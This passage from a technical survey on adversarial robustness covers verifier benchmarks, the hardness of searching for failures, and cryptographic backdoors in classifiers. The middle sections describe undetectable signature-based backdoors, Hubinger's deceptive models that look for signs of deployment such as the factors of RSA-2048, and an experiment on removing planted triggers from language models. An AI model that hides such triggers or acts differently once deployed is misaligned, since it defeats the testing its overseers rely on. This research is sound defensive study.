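| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Residual network, Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but its 18 tasks range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values, and when the set of allowed inputs is small, most units stay on or stay off across the whole set. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but were much harder, even though the attacker could change each pixel by only 1/255. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks. Those proofs deserve some caution,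 because ACT gave ten incorrect results on other tasks and the transformer benchmark contains few known failures against which to check them.

Even the best verification tools can fail on some tasks when a network was trained to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe six such image classifiers. α,β-CROWN attempted 60,000 tasks on them, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per task, and ran out of time on 4.99% of all tasks and 14.33% of those for the worst network.

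Verifiers are still far from being able to handle language models. The competition's one text benchmark uses classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, whose inputs are lists of 30 numbers that summarise a sentence. A language model computes these numbers, but the proofs cover only the small classifier. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks usually have to give up completeness. An incomplete verifier's proofs are still valid, but when it fails to find one, the network may be either robust or vulnerable.

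### How many failures a gradient search misses

The competition's results can also be used to count the failures that a simple attack misses. One entry, SuperSimple, was a deliberately basic tool that searches with PGD and then tries to prove robustness without splitting the problem into cases. On several benchmarks the stronger tools settled every task, so the exact number of tasks with a failing input is known. The table uses these exact numbers except in the last row, which uses the largest number that any tool found.

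| Networks | Tasks with a failing input | Found by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 662 | 662 |
| Malware classifiers | 29 | 29 |
| Digit classifier with sheared images | 8 | 8 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 47 | 38 |
| Networks built from 3-SAT formulas | 50 | 34 |
| Networks with planted failures | 45 | 0 |

The basic search missed no failures on three of the four groups of trained networks. On the fourth, the aircraft networks, it missed 9 of 47, although these networks have only five input variables. Many of the aircraft tasks cover a wide range of flight conditions instead of small changes to one input, which makes a search more likely to miss a failure.

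The sentence classifiers had been adversarially trained with PGD on boxes like those in the test, but 61% of the 1,080 test boxes still contained a failing input. PGD found a failure in every box that contained one. The problem here was the training, which had left many failures that the same kind of search could find.

The vision transformers had mostly been trained against PGD too, and they provide a test of a much more thorough search. The benchmark's designers ran PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts on each image, then discarded the images where it succeeded and those that were easy to verify. No tool found a failure on any of the 200 remaining images, and α,β-CROWN proved that 123 of them had none. The other 77 could still have failures that PGD missed, but none have been found so far.

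Four tools solved all 100 tasks on the networks built from 3-SAT formulas, even though the hardness proofs use networks of this type and half of the tasks have no failing input. The formulas had at most 100 variables, which is too few for the worst-case growth to make them intractable for a modern verifier. The networks with planted failures are more worrying, because SuperSimple found none of the 45 failures that α,β-CROWN found. A network can therefore contain failures that a basic gradient search misses, and a designer can use cryptography to plant failures that no efficient search will find. But these networks were built to hide their failures, so they provide little evidence about how often ordinary training produces hidden ones.

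### From all networks to one trained model

A hardness theorem describes how the search effort grows over a whole family of networks, so every network in use could still be easy to search. Some families, such as linear classifiers, are always easy to search. Marro and Lombardi list other cases from earlier research, including fast attacks on classifiers for data whose features vary independently. For classifiers that compare a quadratic polynomial with a threshold, a fast algorithm either finds a failing input or proves that none exists. A developer who used such a model could train on its true worst inputs, and the premise that no feasible search finds all failures would be false.

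Nobody knows whether trained neural networks are easy in this sense. A proof either way would need assumptions about the training data and the learning algorithm, and Marro and Lombardi think such a proof would be very difficult except in special cases.

If P ≠ NP, no fast search is guaranteed to find a failure in every network that has one, so a developer cannot get a general guarantee by improving the attack. This does not imply that any particular trained model has failures that its developers' attacks miss. A complete verifier can often determine whether a small network has a failure, but no existing method can do this for large language models, so a model may still have one when a search finds nothing.

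## Failures triggered by inputs nobody can construct

A developer can know exactly which inputs make a model fail and still be unable to produce one. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano illustrated this with a model that behaves badly if it finds the factors of a particular large number in its input, and behaves well otherwise. This model is designed to have a failure that no feasible search can reach. The hardness theorems leave open whether a given trained model has such failures.

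### The factors of RSA-2048

The number is RSA-2048, from a public factoring challenge. It has 617 digits and is the product of two primes that nobody is known to have found. Multiplying two primes is much easier than recovering them from their product. Anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but someone who sees only 8,051 has to try a number of divisors to find those factors. At 617 digits, a computer can still check a pair of factors almost instantly, but no known method finds the pair in a realistic time on ordinary computers. Guessing is hopeless because there are about 10^305 primes with 1,024 bits, the usual length of the factors of such a number.

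Adversarial training has no example of this failure to train on, because its search never produces one. Two numbers whose product is very close to RSA-2048 are easy to find, but they don't trigger the failure or help the search find the true factors. The search-relative risk R(B) is therefore zero for every budget too small to factor the number, but the worst-case risk R* is 100% if the threat model lets an attacker add a few hundred tokens of text.

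This remains true even if the developer has worked out the whole mechanism from the model's weights. The developer could then describe the failing input, but the training loop requires the input itself. Relaxed adversarial training, a proposed response, lets the adversary submit a description instead. A developer who understood the mechanism could also delete it or refuse to release the model. The example therefore counts against relying on a search for inputs, but much less against inspecting the model.

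After release, someone may factor RSA-2048 and publish the result. Anyone could then copy the factors into a prompt, and a model that reads web pages might come across them by accident. The attack would take a single query, although no amount of computation available during training would have been enough to find the factors.

### Conditions that are easier to check than to satisfy

Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, extended the example to any condition that a model can check more easily than an adversary can find an input that meets it. Hubinger was worried about deceptive models, which behave well during training but aim to do something else after deployment. Such a model would have a reason to look for signs that training is over, and signs that nobody can fake during training would be the most useful to it.

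One of Hubinger's examples needs no cryptography. A model trained on web text can often tell roughly when a text was written, and a date after the end of training suggests deployment. A bare date is a poor trigger because a developer can write any year into a test prompt. Detailed news of later events would be harder to fake, since nobody can write next year's news accurately. But the model can only judge whether the news is plausible, so a developer who invents a convincing story may still set off the failure. A future message with a digital signature would be a much stronger trigger, because the model could verify the signature and only the signer could produce it.

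Hubinger also considered conditions that nobody knows can be met. One example is a text for which SHA-512, a standard function that turns any text into 512 bits, produces 512 zeros. Such a text very probably exists, but nobody has proved it, and finding one by guessing would take about 2^512 tries. An adversary can prove that a failing input exists for the RSA-2048 condition, because mathematicians know that the number is not prime. But an adversary who discovers the hash condition can't show that it will ever be met, so the developer can't tell whether the model is dangerous or merely contains a check that no input will ever pass.

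Random failures are easier to handle, because a long run of acceptable answers in training limits their expected frequency later. Like the 3/n bound, this reasoning assumes that training and deployment do not differ in any way that affects the model's behaviour. Hubinger points out that this is especially hard to ensure when a deceptive model is looking for such differences.

### A signature check inside a classifier

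*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) shows how a dishonest developer could build such a failure into any classifier. In the paper's example, a bank pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The company can then sell applicants the changes that guarantee approval.

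The mechanism uses a digital signature scheme with two keys. The secret key signs a message, and the public key lets anyone check that the signature belongs to that message. Someone without the secret key cannot feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

The backdoored classifier treats one part of every input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. While computing its ordinary answer, it uses the public key to check whether the signature is valid for the message. On practically every normal input the signature is invalid, and the classifier returns its ordinary answer. If the signature is valid, the classifier instead returns whatever answer the company has chosen. To trigger the failure, the company signs the message part of an input and writes the signature into the rest.

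The change can be very small. Some common signatures are 512 bits long. VGG16, the large image classifier from the verification competition, receives 150,528 values per image, so a signature would fit into the last bit of 512 of them, changing each by at most 1/255 of its range. Every image would then have a failing input inside a box with ε = 1/255, and finding it would require forging a signature.

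Garg and colleagues had earlier used signatures defensively, to build a classification task on which attackers with limited computation fail. Both uses rely on the same mathematics, and whether it protects users depends on whether anyone holds the secret key.

Each signature fits only one message, so someone who captures a triggered input still can't trigger the backdoor on another input. Training on captured inputs may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a malicious trainer can convert any network into one of similar size that computes the same function but that gradient descent never changes, whatever the loss function. The new network has enough redundancy that changing any single weight has no effect on its output, so the gradient is zero. However, a developer would soon notice that training had no effect.

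The same paper also proposes averaging the classifier's output over noisy copies of the input, a remedy that doesn't require finding the backdoor. This works if the noise is much larger than the change that triggers the backdoor. But a trainer who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs larger changes, and more noise makes the classifier less accurate.

### What "undetectable" means

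A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish a backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. Black-box undetectability assumes the algorithm can only submit inputs and read outputs. White-box undetectability is a stronger claim because it must hold even when the algorithm also receives all the weights.

The signature construction is black-box undetectable if one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to invert) exist. Most cryptography needs at least this assumption. Someone who inspects the model's internals may well notice the signature check, because the construction does not conceal it. But even with the full description of the model, nobody without the secret key can efficiently find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, and adversarial training would need such an input.

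For white-box undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues used much simpler networks, with one hidden layer and randomly chosen first-layer weights. In one version, each hidden unit computes a cosine. The trainer chooses weights that look random but are all related to a secret vector. Adding this vector to an input shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses its sign and therefore the classification. The trainer follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Distinguishing these weights from truly random ones is at least as hard as certain lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in a regular grid of points in many dimensions. A similar construction for ReLU networks relies instead on the assumption that it is hard to find a small, fully connected group planted in a large random graph.

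Failing inputs can be easy to find even when a backdoor is undetectable. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that an outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples for the cosine network than the key provides. The same attack must work about equally well on honestly trained networks of this type, since otherwise it would be an efficient test for the backdoor. In the signature construction, by contrast, the check may be visible, but a search can't find the failing inputs.

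Goldwasser and colleagues regard undetectable backdoors as a major obstacle to certifying robustness. If a training algorithm always produced perfectly robust models but also had a white-box undetectable backdoor, no efficient test could distinguish a robust model from one that fails near every input. But a certificate that a developer can compute quickly is an efficient test, because a model that fails inside the certified box can't receive one. So a training method that reliably produces such certificates can't have an undetectable backdoor that works within the same box.

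The white-box proofs also cover few of the networks in use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that these proofs require a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution, and that no such distribution is known for pretrained models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models but relies on a still-impractical way of scrambling programs. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies a related construction to modern image classifiers, including transformers.

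### Failures that nobody planted

All of these backdoors need someone to plant them, and ordinary training may never produce anything similar. If the factors of RSA-2048 never appear in the training data, a mechanism triggered by them never affects the loss, so gradient descent does not push the network toward it. Bogdanov and colleagues also note that cryptography usually relies on exact arithmetic in rigid mathematical structures, which networks trained on noisy data do not easily express.

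Hubinger's deceptive model is a possible exception, because it would choose a trigger by reasoning about its situation, so training would not have to reward that particular trigger. If the model could run code, it also would not need to learn exact multiplication in its weights. But this exception matters only if training can produce deceptive models, and the RSA-2048 example provides no evidence that it can.

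Bogdanov and colleagues give a more direct answer for one class of networks. They start from the puzzle of choosing a plus or minus sign for each of 1,000 random numbers, drawn from a standard normal distribution, so that the total is as close to zero as possible. There are 2^1000 ways to choose the signs, or about 10^301, so some choice almost certainly brings the total within 10^−298 of zero. But for long lists, the best known fast method leaves a total much further from zero.

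A network whose first layer multiplies the input by fixed random weights contains a similar puzzle, in which each unit's weights form one list of numbers. Adding the right pattern of plus and minus ones to an input barely changes the first layer's outputs or the network's answer. Such a pattern almost certainly exists when the layer compresses many input values into few outputs. But if lattice problems are as hard as researchers believe, no efficient algorithm can find any pair of inputs whose first-layer outputs are nearly as close, even in an honestly trained network.

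A dishonest trainer can choose the pattern first and then draw weights to fit it. When the layer compresses strongly enough, these weights are so close to truly random ones that no test can tell them apart much better than guessing, even with unlimited computation. Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantee covers only efficient tests.

This result shows that inputs with a special effect can be infeasible to construct even when nobody planted them. It does not show that ordinary training produces hidden bad behaviour, because it requires the first layer to stay random and frozen throughout training and the later layers not to stretch or shrink distances too much. The effect is that two different inputs get nearly the same output, which is not always a failure. In a photograph with 256 brightness levels, changing each value by one level leaves the picture looking the same, so the same answer would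 be correct. It would be a failure only for inputs where changes of this size alter the meaning.

### When a hardness assumption turns out to be false

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard or that one-way functions exist. The evidence is mainly that many capable people have looked for fast algorithms and failed to find them. Two developments in 2026 showed again that such evidence can mislead.

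In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams) refuted two hypotheses that researchers had used to argue that many other problems can't be solved much faster. The first was that deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero (3SUM) takes time close to n². The second was that finding the shortest route between every two points in a network (all-pairs shortest paths, or APSP) takes time close to n³. The new algorithms lower the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Ignoring constant factors, the first improvement saves less than 2% of the work on a list of a billion numbers.

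These problems were already easy by the standards of cryptography, which needs problems whose difficulty grows faster than any fixed power of their size. The result therefore doesn't make it easier to factor RSA-2048 or forge a signature. But it is a reason to be less confident in assumptions supported mainly by failed attempts to refute them.

The second reminder bears more directly on hidden triggers. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They are withholding their methods and did not say which algorithms are affected, so the announcement doesn't settle whether factoring RSA-2048 has become easier.

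If someone factored RSA-2048, developers could put the factors into the training data and remove that failure. The argument would then need a different condition, and there are many. Ruling out every such condition would take something like a practical, fast algorithm for NP-complete problems. With that algorithm, whenever a check is quick to run, an input that passes it would also be quick to find. Both developers and attackers could then find failing inputs that are out of reach today.

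The December announcement also shows why an infeasible trigger can still be dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI write that the weaknesses "have always existed". If a model released in 2024 had a trigger that relied on one of the affected schemes, its developers could not have produced the trigger in any test, but someone who knows the weakness might be able to now. An attacker's search power can therefore increase after a model's release through a discovery its developers could not have anticipated.

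The lattice assumptions behind the work of Bogdanov and colleagues and the cosine backdoor have held up better. Anthropic separately found a new quantum attack on lattice cryptography. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack applies to lattices with a special algebraic structure and is far too slow to threaten current standards. Anthropic reported no better attacks for ordinary computers, and some of its results strengthen the case for lattices without that structure, the kind these backdoors use. Bogdanov and colleagues wrote in July that neural networks were not expected to break standard cryptography. The December announcement casts doubt on that forecast, but not on the lattice assumption their theorem needs.

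### Removing a backdoor with and without its trigger

A trigger can survive training without being cryptographic, as long as the training data never contain it. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, tested this on five sizes of the open language model Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Hubinger and colleagues had found in 2024 that planted backdoors can survive safety training, most persistently in the largest models.

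Canale first trained each model to give a fixed hostile reply whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt, and each model then did so almost every time. Canale then trained each model on harmless prompts paired with its own normal answers. In one condition the defender knew the trigger and included it in half of these prompts, while in the other none of the prompts contained it. The goal was to reduce the hostile reply to at most 10% of triggered prompts.

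When the defender knew the trigger, 128 to 256 training examples were enough to reach the goal at all five model sizes. Without it, only the model with 3 billion parameters reached the goal within 4,096 examples, at least sixteen times as many. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters still gave the hostile reply to most triggered prompts at the end of training. Most of the difficulty therefore came from not knowing the trigger, but the success at 3 billion parameters shows that training can sometimes remove a failure without an example of it.

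The experiment's design probably favoured the backdoor. Canale stored it in separate, frozen weights, so the safety training could counteract the backdoor but not edit it. The experiment also used only one trigger, and the blind defender never searched for it. Unlike the factors of RSA-2048, this trigger was easy to write down once known, so a search might have found it.

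## Proved limits on defending against a stronger attacker

If a developer can't find a failure, an attacker with no more computing power and no secret knowledge usually can't find it either. Several theorems make this idea exact by limiting how much the attacker and the defender may compute and proving what the defender can guarantee within those limits.

### Robustness from digital signatures

Digital signatures, which can hide a backdoor, can also protect a classifier. Garg and colleagues start from any classification task and a classifier that small input changes can fool. In their new version of the task, every input also includes a short signature of its contents and the public key for checking it. The new classifier returns the old classifier's answer if the signature is valid and rejects the input otherwise.

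An attacker who alters the contents needs a valid signature for the altered version, and can't feasibly produce one without the secret key. The attacker could instead try to swap in a public key whose secret key they know. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues encode the public key with an error-correcting code so redundant that turning one encoded key into another takes more changes than the threat model allows.

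An attacker with unlimited computation can still try every possible signature until one works. The signature is short, so replacing it uses few of the allowed changes, and the attacker fools the new classifier at least as often as it fools the old one. The worst-case risk R* can therefore be close to 100%, even though the search-relative risk R(B) is close to zero at every feasible budget.

Some classifiers can't reject an input, for example when a car has to respond to a traffic sign. Garg and colleagues built a two-class task for such classifiers. Inputs in class 1 carry many copies of a valid signature, and inputs in class 0 carry many copies of an invalid one. The classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is valid. An attacker can't turn a 1 into a 0 because spoiling every copy takes too many changes. Turning a 0 into a 1 requires forging a valid signature. Only an attacker with unlimited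 computing power can do this, and that attacker succeeds on half of all inputs.

Both constructions protect the classifier by adding signatures to the data, without making it any better at interpreting the contents. A camera could sign its photographs, but it would also sign a photograph of a tampered road sign. The result is therefore little evidence that signatures can protect image recognition.

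Garg and colleagues also proved a converse, that if limited attackers succeed noticeably less often than unlimited ones on a task whose examples are easy to generate, the task yields NP problems that are hard on average. To construct these problems, one trains a classifier, draws an example and writes a logical formula that has a solution exactly when some allowed input makes the classifier fail. The unlimited attackers' success rate is the share of these formulas that have a solution, and efficient algorithms can't find solutions as often. Proving this kind of robustness therefore requires an assumption at least as strong as P ≠ NP.

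### Robust classifiers that are infeasible to learn

Limits on computation can also hurt the defender. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, considered four possible reasons why every known classifier was easy to fool: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers have not yet found the right method. Their theorems count against the data explanation and show that the computation explanation is possible.

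If a finite list of candidates contains a robust classifier, a learner can find one by measuring each candidate's worst-case loss on the training examples and keeping the best candidate. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. An exponentially long list therefore requires little data, but checking every candidate takes far too long.

Bubeck and colleagues then built a task and proved that no algorithm of a common type does much better on it. The data look like random noise in most directions, but in a few hidden directions the two classes are far apart. Even there, the data match noise on many simple statistics, which makes the directions hard to detect. A classifier that used these directions would withstand large changes to the input. A simple linear classifier is easy to learn and accurate on ordinary inputs, but it isn't robust.

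The proof covers algorithms that learn only from averages over the data, including stochastic gradient descent. The number of averages these algorithms need to learn a robust classifier grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, even if each average is extremely precise. This holds however much computation goes into each average, so adversarial training by gradient descent would fail on this task even with a perfect search for the worst input. Other types of algorithm might succeed, although Bubeck and colleagues believe the task is hard for them too.

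Garg and colleagues added signatures to a task of this kind. Unlimited attackers can then fool any efficiently learned classifier on almost every input, but a classifier that withstands limited attackers exists. There may also be a classifier that withstands even unlimited attackers, but that no efficient algorithm can learn.

### Transferable attacks and adversarial defences

None of these results establishes how large an advantage an attacker needs. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2026) addresses this by measuring each side's computation as the number of logic gates in a circuit, which is close to running time. In its setting, attackers may submit any input, not only small changes to a natural one, and defenders may flag inputs as suspicious.

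A *transferable attack* is a single procedure that beats every defender up to a given size without seeing any defender's model. Each defender answers the attack's inputs and decides which to flag. The attack succeeds if every defender answers many of the inputs wrongly and flags them about as often as it flags natural inputs. Without the condition on flags, an attacker could succeed by sending bizarre inputs that nobody can answer.

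An *adversarial defence* is a published model that is accurate on natural inputs, together with a published rule for flagging inputs. The rule's random choices stay secret. For every attacker up to a given size, including those who study the model and the rule, either the model must answer mostly correctly or the rule must flag the attacker's inputs at a different rate from natural ones.

These definitions are not opposites. If no transferable attack exists, every attack fails against some defender, but it might be a different defender each time. Gluch and colleagues proved that a large enough difference in size removes this problem. For any size S, every classification task that a sufficiently small circuit can learn has at least one of the following:

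- a transferable attack of size O(S), meaning at most a constant times S, that beats all defenders smaller than about √S
- an adversarial defence of size O(S) that withstands all attackers smaller than about √S

If S = 10^12 and we ignore constant factors, either one attack with a trillion gates beats every defence with up to about a million gates, or one defence with a trillion gates withstands every attack with up to about a million gates. The full statement divides √S by the logarithm of S, which lowers the weaker side's limit to roughly 20,000 gates.

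The theorem requires the stronger side to have about √S times as many gates as the other, so the required advantage grows with the budgets. At S = 10^24, that is a trillion times as many. The theorem guarantees nothing when both sides have a trillion gates, or when one side has a trillion and the other has a thousand times as many. Nobody knows whether some classification tasks have neither an attack nor a defence when the advantage is smaller than the theorem requires.

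The guarantees are also fairly weak. If the task is learnable with an error rate of 1%, the theorem's attack makes every small defender wrong at least 10% of the time and changes how often it flags inputs by less than one percentage point. The theorem's defence either answers less than 25% of an attacker's inputs wrongly or changes how often it flags inputs by at least 0.005 percentage points. Detecting a change that small could take millions of inputs, and wouldn't reveal which of them came from the attacker.

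### Where the square root comes from

The proof treats attack and defence as a game in which the attacker and the defender each choose a small circuit. The defender's score rises with correct answers and with its ability to tell the attack from natural inputs. The table gives the share of correct answers for each pairing in an example game with two attacks and two defenders.

| | Defender A | Defender B |
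|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 90% | 10% |
| Attack 2 | 10% | 90% |

Each attack beats only one of the two defenders, and not the same one. By picking at random, the attacker can hold either defender to 50%, and the defender can score 50% against either attack. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a balance of this kind in every finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss.

The best random mixture could involve an enormous number of circuits, but a later theorem by Lipton and Young shows that a nearly optimal mixture needs only about √S of them here. Each circuit has size about √S, so the whole mixture has size about S, which is why the gap is quadratic.

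If the balance favours the attacker, the attacker's mixture is a transferable attack. If it favours the defender, the developer publishes an ordinarily trained model and keeps the defender's mixture for the flagging rule. A secret coin toss decides whether the rule flags inputs that the mixture marks as suspicious or inputs on which the mixture and the published model disagree. The two disagree whenever the mixture is right and the published model is wrong, so an attack that causes the model to err also changes the flagging rate.

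Unlike real attackers, the attackers in the game don't see the published model. The proof therefore lets an attacker in the game train a copy of the model, which requires the task to be learnable by a small circuit.

In one task, each natural input shows a bit next to an encrypted copy of it, and the correct answer is the bit that was encrypted. A model can learn this task by reading the visible bit. The attack replaces the visible bit with a random one, which is wrong half the time, and a defender who can't break the encryption can't tell when the two bits differ.

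In another task, the model must decide whether a number lies above an unknown threshold. The defence flags every number between the highest training example labelled below the threshold and the lowest one labelled above it. The answer is certain outside that interval, so this defence works against attackers of any size.

For a practical task such as image recognition, the theorem doesn't determine which of the two exists. It also gives no practical way to build either, because the proof relies on optimal play in a game over all small circuits. Even if a defence exists for some task, adversarial training may not find it.

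### Computing after the input arrives

In a generative task, such as answering a question in free text, the proof fails because an input can have many valid answers, so a disagreement between two answers no longer means that one is wrong. Gluch and colleagues also constructed a generative task that has neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence when the stronger side's advantage is slightly less than quadratic. The result depends on several strong cryptographic assumptions. It is still open whether every learnable generative task has one or the other at a quadratic or larger advantage.

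The task uses a long computation whose steps must run one after another. Each input contains a state of this computation, the number of steps ℓ taken to reach it and a proof that the state is correct. A valid answer is a state at least √ℓ steps later, with its own proof. Natural inputs come from early in the computation. Half of these inputs are encrypted in a way that lets a model compute with them without learning the step number.

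Suppose a developer can run about 10^12 steps in training and then publishes a fixed model. An attacker gives the model an early state and repeatedly feeds each answer back as the next input. About two million valid answers in a row would reach step 10^12. The model must fail by then or soon after, because it can't supply states that nobody has computed. The attacker finds the state at which the model fails, encrypts it and submits it. Nobody without the decryption key can distinguish this input from a natural one.

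A defender who can compute after receiving the input avoids this failure by continuing from the state the attacker supplied. Even if that state is at step 10^12, a valid answer takes only a million more steps, a millionth of the work done in training. Gluch and colleagues call this an active adversarial defence. The attacker can't defeat it with a much later state, because the attacker can't compute that far either. This procedure also rules out a transferable attack, because the defender's size is only slightly above √S and no attack of size O(S) can fool it.

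The advantage depends on how much each side may compute per answer, and the theorem limits the published model to less than about √S. With a higher limit, the developer could build the extra steps into the published model. The active defence answers without using the trained model, so it is only loosely related to experiments in which language models resisted more attacks when they reasoned for longer.

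This kind of separation is impossible for classification, because a developer can put the extra computation into the flagging rule and flag any input on which its result differs from the published model's.

### Checking each input for nearby failures

Computation after the input arrives can still help a classifier defend against small changes, as Marro and Lombardi showed with a method called Counter-Attack. For each input, the method searches the surrounding box of size ε for another input that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it flags the original input and passes it to a slower but more reliable system, such as a person.

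An exact search detects every attack that changes the answer by moving an input by at most ε. The original input lies inside the box around the altered one, so the search will find either the original or another input with a different answer.

Consider a classifier whose answer changes at 0.5, with ε = 0.1. If an attacker moves an input from 0.42 to 0.51, the check covers the range from 0.41 to 0.61, which contains both answers, so it flags the input. It would also flag an unaltered input at 0.45. An attacker allowed changes of up to 0.2 could escape the check by moving the input from 0.42 to 0.61, because the classifier gives the same answer everywhere from 0.51 to 0.71.

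Running the exact check is NP-hard. Finding a larger change that escapes the check belongs, in general, to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which researchers believe is harder than NP. This reverses the usual situation, in which robust training is harder than attacking. But the result about the attacker covers only the worst case, and Marro and Lombardi expect such attacks to be easy in practice when the allowed changes are much larger than ε.

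The defender must also solve an NP-hard search problem for every input, although complete verifiers can often do this on small networks. An attack such as PGD takes less computation, but it may miss a nearby point where the network's answer changes and so let an unsafe input through. An incomplete verifier never clears an unsafe input, but it may flag safe ones.

Adversarial training can make this defence more practical. A more robust model has fewer non-adversarial inputs close to a point where its answer changes, so the check flags fewer of them.

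### Training with a perfect or imperfect attack

Montasser and colleagues ask what a developer can guarantee when training uses the attack as a black box. They define a perfect attack oracle as a procedure that takes a model and a labelled example and either returns an allowed input on which the model fails or confirms that none exists. The learning algorithm doesn't need a description of the threat model, because the oracle contains it.

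The simplest algorithm goes through the training examples repeatedly and updates the model after every failure the oracle finds, until the model is robust on all of them. If some model in the class is fully robust, the number of updates is at most the Littlestone dimension d, the same limit that applies to developers who keep updating a model after its release. The algorithm needs about d examples and d² oracle calls, ignoring factors that depend on the desired accuracy and confidence. The resulting model also has low worst-case risk on new examples.

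For the threshold task with 32-bit numbers, d is 32 and d² is about 1,000. For a network with a million parameters, the upper limit on d given earlier is 32 million, which would make d² about 10^15. A more efficient algorithm can make fewer calls, but Montasser and colleagues proved that some classes always require about d calls.

If the training attack A is imperfect, about d examples and d calls are still enough for a guarantee. But the guarantee limits only A's success rate, s(A, f), and it holds only if A doesn't change over time.

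An attack with a known rate of misses would support a stronger conclusion. Suppose that whenever an example has a failing input, the attack finds one with probability at least q. Its success rate is then at least q times the worst-case risk, which gives

R* ≤ s(A, f) / q

If q were 0.5 and the attack succeeded on 1% of examples, the worst-case risk would be at most 2%. But q has to hold for the finished model, and training can favour models on which the search performs badly. Results on other models are a poor guide, because the basic gradient search in the verification competition found every failure on some networks and none on others.

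## What networks learn from a weak attack in training

Between 2016 and 2020, researchers trained image classifiers with searches of very different quality and then attacked them with much stronger ones. Some networks lost all their robustness under the stronger attack, while others lost only a few percentage points. How close the training search came to the worst allowed input mattered more than how long it ran.

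### Two ways to lower the training loss

Uesato and colleagues' notion of obscurity, the gap between a model's true and measured risk, gives a simple description of what adversarial training minimises:

measured loss = worst-case loss − obscurity

Training can lower the measured loss either by removing failures or by making them harder for the attack to find, as in the earlier example with a flat score. Gradient descent uses only the measured loss, so nothing in the objective favours removing failures over hiding them.

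The one-step search is exact on a linear model, so it can go wrong only when the network is not linear inside the box. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) measured how close a network is to linear there using gradient alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the box around it. An alignment of 1 means that the two gradients always point the same way, and an alignment near 0 means that they are almost perpendicular.

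When alignment is high, the step lands close to the worst input, and training on that input removes real failures. When alignment is near 0, the slopes at the original image poorly predict the loss at the corner where the step lands. A network can then have low loss at that corner and high loss elsewhere in the box.

### Label leaking

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes another shortcut, which a large classifier learned when trained on ImageNet photographs with the gradient-sign step. The attack made test images easier for the network to classify, raising its accuracy from 76.6% on unmodified images to 88.7% on images attacked with ε = 8/255.

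Kurakin and colleagues called the cause label leaking. The gradient-sign step raises the loss computed with the correct label, so the change it makes to the image depends on that label. For a linear classifier with two classes and weights w, the step subtracts ε · sign(w) from every image in the positive class and adds it to every image in the negative class. A network that learns to recognise this pattern can identify the class from the change alone. In a deep network the pattern varies between images, but the group believed it was still predictable enough to learn.

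The effect disappeared when they used a step that moved each image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, which didn't require the correct label. It also disappeared when the attack took several steps. They then rechecked the MNIST classifier from 2014 and found that it had leaked labels too, on 79 of 10,000 test digits. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused many more errors than that.

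Stopping the leak did not make the ImageNet network robust. The table gives its accuracy at ε = 8/255 after training with the step towards the least likely class.

| Test attack | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Ten steps towards the least likely class | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Ten steps away from the correct class | 26.4% | 23.5% |

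Adversarial training made the network almost as accurate on attacked images as on unmodified ones when the attacker took a single step. When the attacker took ten smaller steps with the same goal, the network was hardly more accurate than one with no defence.

Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step examples, but gained no robustness and suspected that they needed much larger networks. Mądry and colleagues succeeded with multi-step training in 2017, on the smaller images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their smallest networks learned to give every image the same answer, which confirmed that size mattered.

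### Catastrophic overfitting

A network can become robust under one-step training and then lose its robustness within a single epoch (one pass through the training data). Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded one case at around epoch 23 of 30, training on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255.

| Measured on test images | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
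|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the one-step attack | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy against PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

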